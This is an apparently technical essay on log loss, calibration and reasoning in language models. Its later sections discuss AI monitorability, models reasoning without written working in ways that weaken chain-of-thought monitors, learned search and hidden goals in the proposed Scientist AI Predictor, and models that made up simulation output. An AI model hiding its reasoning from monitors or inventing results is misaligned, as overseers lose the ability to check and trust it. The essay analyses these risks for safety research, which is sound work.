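Parity is much easier to learn if only a few bits matter. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, so a feature's typical correlation with one of these parities can be as large as 1/140. If the parity can involve any subset of the 50 bits, the typical correlation can be no larger than about 1/34,000,000.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained a variety of networks to compute the parity of two to four bits in inputs of at most 30 bits. For every main architecture and loss function, including cross-entropy, at least a fifth of random trials succeeded within 100,000 steps at a suitable learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the input length, with a larger exponent when more bits were relevant. In most runs, the loss stayed level for a long time and then fell quickly.

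The networks do not appear to have found the right bits by random search. Random search would sometimes succeed early, and in a million trials none did. How long a run took also depended mainly on its initial weights and very little on the order of the examples. During the plateau, the weights moved steadily away from their starting values, which they did not do when the labels were noise.

Barak and colleagues explain this progress with the gradient at the start of training. In a simple case where all the weights start out equal, the gradients for relevant and irrelevant bits differ by about n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the number of input bits and k the number that matter. For three relevant bits out of 50, the difference is 1/50, ignoring constant factors, and averaging over roughly 2,500 examples is enough to detect it. They also prove that an idealised network has an error rate of at least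 49% for almost all of training. The square-root relation makes such a plateau less surprising, since a gradient of 0.01 can accompany a saving of only 0.0003 bits. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't show whether the gradient is useful.

With more relevant bits, the plateau can outlast any realistic training run. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict text that contained 50 random bits and their parity. A quarter of the sequences worked through the bits one at a time before giving the parity, and the rest gave it immediately. The models soon learned to produce correct worked solutions, and did so a quarter of the time, as in the data. When they answered immediately, their accuracy was still at chance after more than ten million sequences. A perfect predictor would save 0.75 bits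 per sequence. A shallow transformer can represent the parity function, so Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the failure to too few examples. With 11 or 12 bits, prediction training eventually succeeded.

When these models always chose the most probable next token, they answered immediately and did no better than chance until worked solutions made up more than about a third of the data. The threshold follows from calibration. A worked solution starts by copying the first input bit, and a guessed answer matches that bit half the time. If a share c of the data consists of worked solutions, a calibrated model that has just written this bit assigns probability (1 − c)/(1 + c) to stopping there, which is above 50% when c is below 1/3.

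Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, then raised accuracy to 100% within a small number of further sequences by getting the models to write out the steps every time. The models had already learned this better procedure, but log loss had rewarded them for using it only as often as the training text did.

### Calibration as the absence of a slope

Correcting miscalibration is usually easier than learning a new procedure, because the only feature it needs is the forecast. Błasiok and colleagues measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average product of the residual and any smooth function of the forecast that stays between −1 and 1. By the gradient formula, this error is the steepest slope of the loss along any such function.

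They compare it with the post-processing gap, the most that a smooth relabelling of the forecasts can lower the loss. The earlier identity allowed any relabelling, including ones that jump abruptly between nearby forecasts. For log loss, Błasiok and colleagues define both quantities in terms of the logit and let the relabelling move a logit by at most 4. They prove that, in nats,

2 × (smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 4 × (smooth calibration error).

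The overconfident forecaster in the coin example predicts 99% and 1% when the true probabilities are 90% and 10%. Its smooth calibration error is 0.09, so the gap must lie between 0.016 and 0.36 nats. The gap is 0.144 nats, which is the forecaster's entire miscalibration loss. If the smooth calibration error is zero, the gap is also zero, however large the grouping loss is.

The rarity calculation suggests why training might remove miscalibration first. Relabelling a given forecast affects every query that receives it, whatever the query's subject, so r can be large. A new procedure may help with only one query in a million, and the network also has to build the feature.

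*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) bounds the smooth calibration error of a model trained on a finite data set. The training objective is squared error plus λ times the squared norm of the model. If training ends within e of the objective's minimum, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √(λ + e). With λ = 0.01 and perfect optimisation (e = 0), the bound is 0.1. On new data, the bound has extra terms that grow with the complexity of the model class and shrink with more training data.

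The proof requires the model class to be closed under smooth relabelling. Fujisawa and Futami show that regression with a Laplace kernel, a standard family, meets this requirement when there is one input variable. It does not meet it when there are several, and for those cases they prove only a weaker guarantee. Their result therefore supports the idea that ordinary regularised training can produce calibration, but does not establish it for large neural networks.

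Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for language models, that a model's confidence in its answers is calibrated exactly when no adjustment from a certain family of changes to its output probabilities would lower the loss. This explains calibration on school mathematics only if no such adjustment would lower the loss on school mathematics alone, not just on the training data as a whole. They consider this plausible if such questions make up a reasonably large part of the training data. For a rare type of question, the gradient towards better calibration may be as hard to detect as the gradient towards a new procedure.

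### When the two terms stop falling

The formulas so far average over the whole distribution of queries. A network trained repeatedly on the same small data set follows the gradient on those examples instead. Once it can separate them almost perfectly, it can keep lowering the training loss by becoming more confident. It then becomes overconfident on new examples, but may still be getting better at telling them apart.

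Berta and colleagues estimated miscalibration and refinement loss after each pass through the training data by recalibrating on held-out examples with temperature scaling. The irreducible loss stays the same throughout training, so a fall in refinement loss is a fall in grouping loss. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Miscalibration reached its minimum first, while refinement loss was still falling. The total loss was lowest between the two terms' minima. For this run, they turned off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to make the effect more visible.

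They then compared two ways of choosing when to stop training, keeping either the version with the lowest held-out loss or the one with the lowest estimated refinement loss. They did ten training runs for each network and data set, and recalibrated both versions before testing.

| Network | Data set | Test loss, stopping at lowest loss (nats) | Test loss, stopping at lowest refinement loss (nats) |
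|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet | SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The improvement was 3% to 4% on CIFAR-100, 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on SVHN. Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-100, so the improvement there came from more informative probabilities.

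Berta and colleagues also tested two kinds of neural network and a decision-tree method on 196 tabular data sets. On average, the total loss reached its minimum before the estimated refinement loss did. Using refinement loss to decide when to stop training helped on most data sets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller ones were too noisy to show a clear pattern.

Their mathematical model shows that the order can also be reversed. It uses logistic regression to separate two overlapping clouds of points, and varies the strength of regularisation instead of the training time. The direction of the weight vector determines the refinement loss, while calibration also requires the right length, since longer vectors give more extreme forecasts. The regularisation strength that gives the best direction may not give the best length. Miscalibration reaches its minimum first when most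 features are about equally informative, as it did with the images, but refinement loss reaches its minimum first when there are a few good features among many poor ones. In some settings, choosing the regularisation strength by refinement loss and then recalibrating lowered the total loss by up to 25%.

These results come from models trained repeatedly on the same examples. Błasiok and colleagues treat the difference between training and test data as negligible when a language model sees each text only once. In that case, overconfidence from repeated examples is a smaller concern, and rare queries and parity illustrate the main limits on refinement.

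## What have experiments with language models measured?

A language model can do more computation on a token by writing out some working before it predicts. Comparing its log loss with and without the working then gives a direct measure of what the computation saves. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use this saving as a training reward (the name is short for reinforcement learning pre-training). The model reads the start of an ordinary text, writes a thought, meaning a passage of working that doesn't become part of the text, and then predicts the next token. The reward is

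reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text).

Here p is the model's forecast after the thought, and p̄ is the forecast of a slightly outdated copy of the model without the thought. If the copy gives the correct digit a probability of 10% and the thought raises it to 90%, the reward is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If a mistaken thought lowers it to 1%, the reward is about −3.32 bits. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text already contains the next token.

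The expected reward is exactly a fall in log loss. Fix the text and the thought, and let p* be the true distribution of the next token. The model writes the thought before it sees the token, so the thought can't influence which token comes next. Averaging the reward over p* gives

expected reward = [−Σ p*(y) log p̄(y)] − [−Σ p*(y) log p(y)].

The first bracket is the expected log loss without the thought, and the second is the expected loss with it. If both forecasts are calibrated, the average reward over many texts and thoughts is the information gain from thinking. If the thought makes the model overconfident, miscalibration loss reduces the reward and can make it negative.

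In the main runs, the model writes 16 thoughts at each chosen position, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The second term in the reward is the same for all 16, so it cancels when the average is subtracted, and the updates compare thoughts only with each other. The model learns to write more useful thoughts but not whether to think at all, since it has to write a thought every time. Hatamizadeh and colleagues credit the outdated copy with keeping training stable, but in their formulas the copy changes only the size of the reported reward.

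One experiment applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using a billion tokens of text. For comparison, the same model was trained on the same tokens in the ordinary way.

| Score (%) | Base model | Continued pretraining | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tests | 30.3 | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 54.2 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 48.5 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
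| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 50.1 | 42.0 | 56.1 |

Continued pretraining produced most of the improvement in mathematics. RLP's lead comes mainly from science and general knowledge, where continued pretraining made the model worse on MMLU. The average also counts those tests twice, once for each of two ways of sampling answers. After both models had the same further training in answering questions, the lead shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6.

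Writing thoughts takes far more computation than ordinary training on the same text. In a shorter experiment that allowed for this, RLP on 170 million tokens averaged 43.4%, compared with 38.0% for continued pretraining on 6 billion. With thoughts limited to 64 tokens, RLP averaged 11.5%, below the untrained model's 34.2%. The average rose to 42.2% with a limit of 2,048 tokens and stayed there when the limit doubled.

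These benchmark scores count each final answer as right or wrong rather than measuring log loss, so a model can improve on them without predicting ordinary text any better. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied the reward to only one randomly chosen token in each document. The results show that rewarding a fall in log loss can make a model better at answering questions, but they don't measure how much a thought reduces log loss on a typical token.

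### Averaging over thoughts restores the hedge

A model's thoughts about the same question can lead to different answers. Suppose that 70% of them end with a 99% forecast for the right answer and the other 30% end with a 99% forecast for the wrong one. The average log loss of a single thought is 2.00 bits, twice that of a predictor that assigns 50% to each answer without writing any thoughts. If we average the forecasts before scoring them, the right answer gets 69.6%, and the loss is 0.52 bits.

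The second proposition in *RLP* covers this case. For any outcome y,

−log [average of p(y | thought)] ≤ average of [−log p(y | thought)],

because minus the logarithm is convex. Averaging forecasts over many thoughts therefore never gives a higher log loss than the average loss of the single thoughts. The two sides are equal only if every thought leads to the same probability for y. In the example, averaging recovers the doubt that each thought had left out, so the combined forecast is a hedge again.

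RLP rewards each thought separately, so a model trained this way loses reward when its confident thoughts disagree. It can lose less by writing thoughts that agree on the right answer more often, or by ending each thought less confidently. If each thought gave its preferred answer 70% probability instead of 99%, the average loss in the example would fall from 2.00 to 0.88 bits.

### Rewarding correct guesses

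In Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong et al., 2025), the model also writes a thought before the next token, but then makes a single guess. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 otherwise, which removes the incentive to hedge. If two continuations have true probabilities of 60% and 40%, guessing in those proportions is right 52% of the time, while always guessing the likelier one is right 60% of the time. Under log loss, by contrast, a forecast of 60% for the likelier continuation has an expected loss of 0.97 bits, while a forecast of 99% has an expected loss of 2.67 bits.

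Dong and colleagues started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model already trained to reason, and used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. They skipped tokens that a small model could predict easily. They measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly on 200 other samples, grouping tokens by the entropy of the original model's forecast. Each group in the table includes the tokens in the rows below it.

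| Entropy of the forecast | Immediate guess, original model | Guess after a thought, original model | Guess after a thought, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 41.6% | 3.3% | 45.1% |
| Above 1.0 | 29.5% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| Above 1.5 | 20.4% | 1.4% | 23.8% |

After training, the gain over an immediate guess was between 3.3 and 4.1 percentage points in every group. Relative to the original accuracy, the gain rose from 8% in the first row to 16% in the last, which covers the most uncertain tokens. But high entropy doesn't mean that computation could help predict a token. In a written solution, "so" and "therefore" may be equally good next words, and more thought wouldn't reveal which one the writer chose. Even after a thought, the trained model guessed wrong on more than three quarters of the most uncertain tokens.

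The original model did far worse with thoughts than without them, although it could already reason about mathematics problems. Extra computation helped only after the model had been trained to use it for this task. The last column therefore combines the effects of thinking and the extra training, which this experiment can't separate.

Dong and colleagues also continued the model's ordinary training on the same problems. Its score on a set of reasoning questions fell from 51.2 to 10.7, whereas Reinforcement Pre-Training raised it to 56.3. Published solutions rarely include the long trial and error that reasoning models write, so training with log loss on those solutions probably taught the model to leave it out. As with parity in the previous section, training a model to lower its loss on a text can make it less likely to write out a useful method that the text omits.

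Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the two rewards on Qwen3-1.7B. With the same amount of computation and the same number of rewarded tokens, RLP averaged 42.9% on benchmarks and Reinforcement Pre-Training averaged 35.7%. When they matched the amount of input text instead, the scores were 43.4% and 41.7%. Some of the difference may arise because a log-likelihood reward is higher for a thought that gives the correct token more probability, even if the model's guess is still wrong.

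Other methods reward thoughts without using either measure. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) insert reasoning into training text and have another language model judge how useful the model's thoughts are. Better reasoning under this method could reflect the judge's standards, so it isn't evidence about log loss.

### Calibration over whole answers

Training applies log loss to tokens, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model's confidence in an answer is the total probability of all responses that express it. Nakkiran and colleagues predict when training on tokens will also calibrate this total. Their argument depends on what the model can compute before it starts generating a response.

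Suppose a base model is asked many factual questions, and on those where its favourite answer has 70% of the probability, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving the favourite from 70% to 60% would lower the log loss. To do this, the model has to change the probability of each token as it writes. Let g be the chance that the response will end up giving the favourite answer if it continues with a particular token. The right adjustment multiplies that token's probability by

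1 − g + 0.64g,

and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. (The 0.64 is the ratio of the new odds, 60 to 40, to the old odds, 70 to 30.) If the favourite answer is Paris, a response that starts with "Paris" has g = 1 and becomes less likely. One that starts with "Rome" has g = 0 and becomes more likely. "It's" could lead to either, with g = 0.7, and keeps its original probability.

To make this adjustment, the model needs to know g for each token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make it given these values. They therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated over answers when it could easily learn to state the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The model doesn't need to know which answer is correct to do this, so researchers can check the condition without an answer key.

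In one test, researchers attached small trainable modules to five Qwen2.5 base models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each module to predict the distribution of its model's answers to school mathematics questions. When the model normally wrote out its working, the module had to predict the answers without it. Models tended to be better calibrated when their modules predicted the distribution more accurately.

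Base models were also well calibrated on trivia and difficult factual questions, whether they answered in a word or in a full sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and a version tuned on example responses with log loss were better calibrated than a version trained further to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The objective for that last step isn't a proper score, so it doesn't reward correct probabilities.

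The earlier finding that base models become underconfident when they write out their working shows that refinement can improve while calibration gets worse. Suppose that, after writing out its working, a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer, which is right 99% of the time. If we score only the forecast that this answer is right, the expected log loss is 0.53 bits, of which 0.45 is miscalibration loss and 0.08 is refinement loss. A model that answers immediately, and assigns 70% probability to a top answer that is right 70% of the time, has a refinement loss of 0.88 bits and no miscalibration loss. The first model's total loss is 0.35 bits lower, and correcting its confidence would reduce it further, from 0.53 to 0.08 bits.

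The share of sampled responses that give a particular answer is an average over thoughts. Averaging guarantees a loss no higher than that of a typical single thought, but these results show that it doesn't guarantee calibration.

### Comparing stated probabilities with exact ones

In most tests of language models, nobody knows the true probability of each answer, so grouping loss is difficult to measure. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, avoided this problem with ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds in which the exact probabilities are known or can be closely approximated by simulation. Each world has eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model receives the starting probability of each class, a full description of how results depend on the class, and the results so far. It must then state the posterior, the probability of each class given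 this evidence. By Bayes' rule,

posterior of a class ∝ starting probability × probability of the results under that class.

Filbry and colleagues scored each answer by the KL divergence from the exact posterior Q to the model's forecast S. Averaged over cases, this extra log loss equals miscalibration loss plus grouping loss. A score of zero means no further computation could lower the expected log loss. They raised any stated probability below one in a million to that value, because a single mistaken zero would make the divergence infinite.

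In the simpler worlds, a formula gives the exact posterior. Five open models answered without written reasoning, and their probabilities differed substantially from the posterior after only a few experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing. The models also chose which experiment to run next, and by the end all five gave the true class, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments.

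Three of the models have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off. With it on, their divergence in the simpler worlds was close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma-4-31B matched the exact agent throughout. The weights were the same in both conditions, so this is a cleaner test of extra computation than the comparison in Reinforcement Pre-Training. It doesn't show how little computation would have been enough, because the models often used thousands of tokens to check a posterior they had already worked out correctly.

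The harder worlds have no such formula, so finding the posterior requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need but couldn't run a simulation in its written reasoning, and more reasoning text didn't compensate for that. Models in this position sometimes made up the simulation's output. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and ran a suitable program, and the model's divergence fell close to zero.

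Filbry and colleagues also tested whether stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model gives an event 60% and its opposite 50%, someone could sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10, though only one can pay out 1.00. When the researchers asked related questions about future events in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced such inconsistencies in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked them in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Having the earlier answers in the same conversation was apparently enough to make the later ones consistent with them.

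These experiments show that extra computation can remove most of the avoidable loss on a question, but not that the models learned this use of computation from training on log loss. Training for a reasoning mode usually includes rewards for correct answers, and the models stated their probabilities as text after that training.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Written reasoning can lower log loss, but the model in the first section had to answer in a single pass. In Wu and colleagues' looped models, five more loops of hidden computation lowered log loss by only about 0.02 bits per byte of ordinary text. Tests on questions that need several steps show much larger changes, but these tests measure accuracy rather than log loss.

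The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, partly to see whether a monitor could catch them doing something harmful. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, which is less useful if the model can do the work without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises these tests. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

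*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, up to a difficulty estimated at about 40 minutes for a strong competition student. The estimated limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. At the doubling times that Redwood Research measured, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take roughly two to three years.

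Apart from the link with perplexity, OpenAI finds that some changes to the architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link and notes reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. This makes the model a difficult case to interpret, because extra loops could improve unwritten reasoning even if the log loss on ordinary text hardly changed.

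Log loss has also been falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If lower log loss leads to better unwritten reasoning, we would expect a jump in that reasoning at about this time. But a larger or deeper network could cause both the lower loss and the better reasoning, by storing more facts and fitting more computation into each pass.

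Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that training a better predictor produces most of a model's intelligence and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. Pachocki therefore proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress across companies.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This improvement must come from something other than a lower base-model loss, such as later training. The index covers many abilities and these models can write out their reasoning, so the result doesn't measure how much unwritten reasoning improves at a fixed perplexity.

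The evidence is therefore consistent with log loss rewarding hidden computation, but it doesn't isolate that reward as the cause. Average perplexity is also a poor measure of the effect because, as with the looped models, an average over ordinary text can hide large reductions in loss on a few tokens. Researchers could look for the effect more directly by training models of different depths on the same text and measuring log loss only on tokens that take several steps to work out.

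## Does the remaining reward push a non-agentic predictor towards internal search?

The Scientist AI is a proposed system that would predict and explain without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) sets out the plan, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) develops a partly formal safety argument for the system's central component, the Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns the probability that y is true. Its designers want it to be accurate without being an agent. But if it hedges on questions it could work out, training can still lower its loss, possibly by producing a search inside the network.

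### The Predictor and the Explainer

Training aims at the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y|x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is a prior over causal models of the world and D_n is a fixed set of n records. An automated process first labels each record as either a fact (a measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement) or a communication act, meaning that a certain source said something. The Predictor can then learn that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth without treating the claim as true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the organisation building the system, gives a sample query: for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the Predictor might return 0.05.

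The consequences of releasing an answer can't affect the training objective, the weight updates or the choice among saved versions of the network. If someone later records these consequences, the record can only become part of a larger data set for a separate training run.

For harder queries, a second model, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements z. The system samples whether each is true, using the Predictor's own probabilities, and averages the resulting forecasts:

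Q(y|x) ≈ average of Q(y|x,z) over the samples.

The Explainer helps if it breaks the problem into steps that the Predictor can judge. Proposing a relevant statement isn't enough. Suppose y is the statement that the ten-thousands digit of 8331 × 5015 is odd, and z is the statement that the carry into that column is odd. If the Predictor can add up the column but gives z a probability of 50%, the averaged forecast for y is still 50%. Now suppose there are 20 steps, the Predictor is calibrated at 99% on each, and its errors are independent. If any error leaves odd and even equally likely, the averaged forecast gives the favoured answer a probability of 91%. The expected loss is then 0.44 bits, down from 1 bit for a 50% forecast.

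A statement is deducible if the data and the query settle it, so that its posterior is exactly 0 or 1. Bengio and colleagues write that when the Predictor gives such a statement a probability between 0 and 1, this reflects limited computation. They leave quantifying this computational uncertainty to future work. Grouping loss is one way to measure it, because if a Predictor is calibrated on deducible statements, all of its loss on them is grouping loss.

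### A cautious forecast can still have a high loss

Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to avoid confident falsehoods, and define a condition called epistemic caution. For a chosen ρ between 0 and 1, the Predictor fails on a query if

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while P_n > ρ.

For example, with ρ = 0.1, a forecast above 95% fails if the posterior is below 90%. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of queries on which its forecast fails shrinks to zero as training continues.

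A Predictor that always gives 50% never fails, because 50% is never above 1 − ρ/2 or below ρ/2. The condition penalises only unjustified confidence, and it can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. For the twelve-digit numbers with ρ = 0.1, a Predictor that gives each number the base rate of 3.7% is calibrated and has an expected loss of 0.229 bits, but it fails on every prime, because 3.7% is below ρ/2 = 5% and the posterior is 100%. A Predictor that always gives 50% passes on every number but has an expected loss of 1 bit.

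The constant forecast doesn't meet the paper's full definition of accuracy, which also requires the Predictor to approach the posterior. It also doesn't minimise the training objective J, which Bengio and colleagues require to be zero at the posterior and positive everywhere else. They don't specify J's form, but if it is the average of KL(P_n‖Q), which is log loss minus the irreducible part, a 50% forecast is optimal only where the posterior is also 50%. Its loss is 0.531 bits above the minimum where the posterior is 90% or 10%, and a full bit above it on a deducible statement. If the training queries include each statement as often as its negation, half of the queried statements are true and the constant forecast is calibrated, so all of this excess is grouping loss.

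Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe a case in which two theories fit all past observations equally well. They write that the system averages over both theories rather than seeking an experiment to decide between them. If the posterior is 50%, a 50% forecast is already optimal, and new data couldn't lower the loss because the target depends only on D_n. But if the data favour one theory and the network hasn't worked out which, the posterior is not 50% and the loss can still fall. Training therefore rewards the system for working out what its existing evidence implies, but not for gathering more.

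Vague forecasts also weaken the system's safety check. Before releasing an answer, surrounding code called the Scaffold gets the Predictor's probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. The Scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. A Predictor that always outputs 50% gives the same probability in both cases, so with any positive α the Scaffold never withholds anything. The same is true of a Predictor that outputs 1% in both cases because it hasn't computed what the answer would let someone do. Bengio and colleagues recommend wide margins, and abstention where the approximation error is large. But setting those margins requires an estimate of the computational uncertainty, which they have not yet quantified.

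The pressure towards sharper answers has a clear benefit for honesty because log loss penalises a Predictor for leaving its deductions out of its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor could be epistemically cautious while its hidden layers contain deductions that its answers don't reveal. If the network has worked out that a number is prime but still assigns this a probability of 3.7%, it incurs 4.8 bits of loss that it could have avoided by using the result.

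### Sharper answers, search and goals

Even if training rewards sharper answers, we need a further argument to conclude that it rewards search, and another to conclude that it rewards goals.

The reward for sharper answers follows almost directly from the objective. If a query has some weight in training and the forecast differs from the posterior, moving the forecast closer to the posterior lowers the loss. The training procedure must also be able to detect the difference. When a program's output is recorded, the procedure can check the forecast against it directly. For a deducible statement that no record settles, it would have to detect the error indirectly, perhaps because the Predictor's probabilities for related statements are inconsistent. Computing the posterior generally takes too much computation, and Bengio and colleagues state requirements for J instead of a complete training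 algorithm. A practical version might therefore reward sharpness on some deducible statements much less than the ideal objective does.

Search is only one kind of computation. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Long multiplication isn't a search in this sense, because every step is fixed. Deciding whether a maze has an exit route of at most 40 moves may well involve search, because the network could generate routes and keep the shortest.

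Log loss depends only on the forecasts. If one network has memorised the answer for every maze in the training data, another uses a good rule of thumb and a third searches, and all three give the same probabilities, they have the same loss. Search has an advantage only if it gives better forecasts than the alternatives that fit in the network, as it might on mazes too varied to memorise and too irregular for rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues point out that, even then, gradient descent has to be able to reach search through a series of changes that mostly improve performance. A search may need many of its parts in place before it improves the forecasts, which is a version of the parity problem.

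A search also doesn't need a goal about the world. The objective of the maze search is route length, and the search ends once the forecast is made. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

Goals about the world would help a predictor reduce its log loss if training scored forecasts after they had influenced events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the result of Brazil's match. The player can predict a defeat and then lose on purpose. A calibrated forecast of 60% has an expected loss of 0.97 bits. If announcing a forecast of 99% could make the event 99% likely, the expected loss would fall by 0.89 bits, to 0.08. In Scientist AI training, the Predictor can't reduce its loss this way because the records are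 fixed before it answers.

Bengio and colleagues express this as a symmetry called consequence-invariance. Shuffling future outcomes in a way that preserves the prior and the past must leave the objective and the training updates unchanged. The symmetry would rule out some kinds of steering in a Predictor that satisfied it, but not all. In one of their examples, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and forecasting "up" makes "up" more likely. A Predictor with this symmetry must treat the two sides of zero as mirror images. It can't drive the counter towards +5 from both directions, but it could drive it towards 0, because that behaviour is symmetric around zero.

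So the objective provides no reward for goals about the world. That is weaker than penalising them. A network could have a goal that makes no difference to its forecasts on the training queries, and its loss would be the same as without it. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on a second argument, that dangerous Predictors are rare. They bound the probability that training has produced one, at any step, by

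C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The paper illustrates the scale with a hypothetical harm that requires 10,000 mistaken safety judgments, each made by 1% of Predictors. If the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

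The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative. That figure is a poor guide to the danger from an inner goal, because one goal could produce all 10,000 mistakes together. In their reply on inner optimizers, they argue that the resulting pattern of mistakes would still be rare among Predictors with the same loss, whatever caused it. Their argument also requires that training not favour that pattern by accident. Consequence-invariance removes any direct signal towards it, but the machinery that makes forecasts sharp could still be correlated with the machinery that a harmful goal would use. Arguments support the conjecture that the pattern is rare and that training favours it little, if at all, but nobody has yet established this for a particular harm.

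### Does scarce computation favour search or suppress it?

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why varied tasks might favour learned search. Count optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training can supply P bits in all. There are N kinds of task, each requiring a completely different policy. The trained network can search for x bits' worth on each task as it arises, but training must first spend f(x) bits on building the search. It divides what is left among the N tasks, so each task receives

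(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

Suppose, for illustration, that P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x². The best choices are then:

| Kinds of task | Bits per task without search | Bits per task with the best amount of search | Of which search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Search hardly helps with ten kinds of task but provides all the improvement with a thousand. Limiting how much search fits into one pass reduces this effect but doesn't reverse it. If x can't exceed 2, the value in the last row becomes 2.96 bits, and search still provides 2 of them.

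A Predictor that answers arbitrary questions faces a great variety of tasks, but they have much in common. Many arithmetic questions share one procedure that involves no search, and many history questions share facts. N and f(x) depend on the training queries and on what the architecture can easily learn, and log loss doesn't determine them.

The paper offers two further reasons to expect search. A general route-finder can have a shorter description than the list of turns through one long maze, so training that favours simple networks may favour the route-finder. People also plan, so a network that predicts people may need to represent planning, and could reuse that machinery. The second reason applies to the Scientist AI because people wrote most of its records, and the Explainer may propose the writers' intentions as causes. Labelling the records as communication acts removes the reason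 to imitate the writers, but the Predictor still has to model them.

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that scarcity makes hidden agendas less likely in two ways. First, a theory of the world that includes a hidden agenda is longer, and each extra bit halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. Second, the network that approximates the posterior never has enough computation, so using some of it to plan a takeover would make its predictions worse elsewhere.

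The two penalties apply to different things. The prior penalises theories, whereas a search procedure in the network's weights is part of how the network evaluates them. Even a theory can overcome the prior's penalty on added length if the addition improves its predictions enough. A theory that is ten bits longer offsets the penalty once it lowers the total log loss on the data by ten bits, for example by 0.001 bits on each of 10,000 records.

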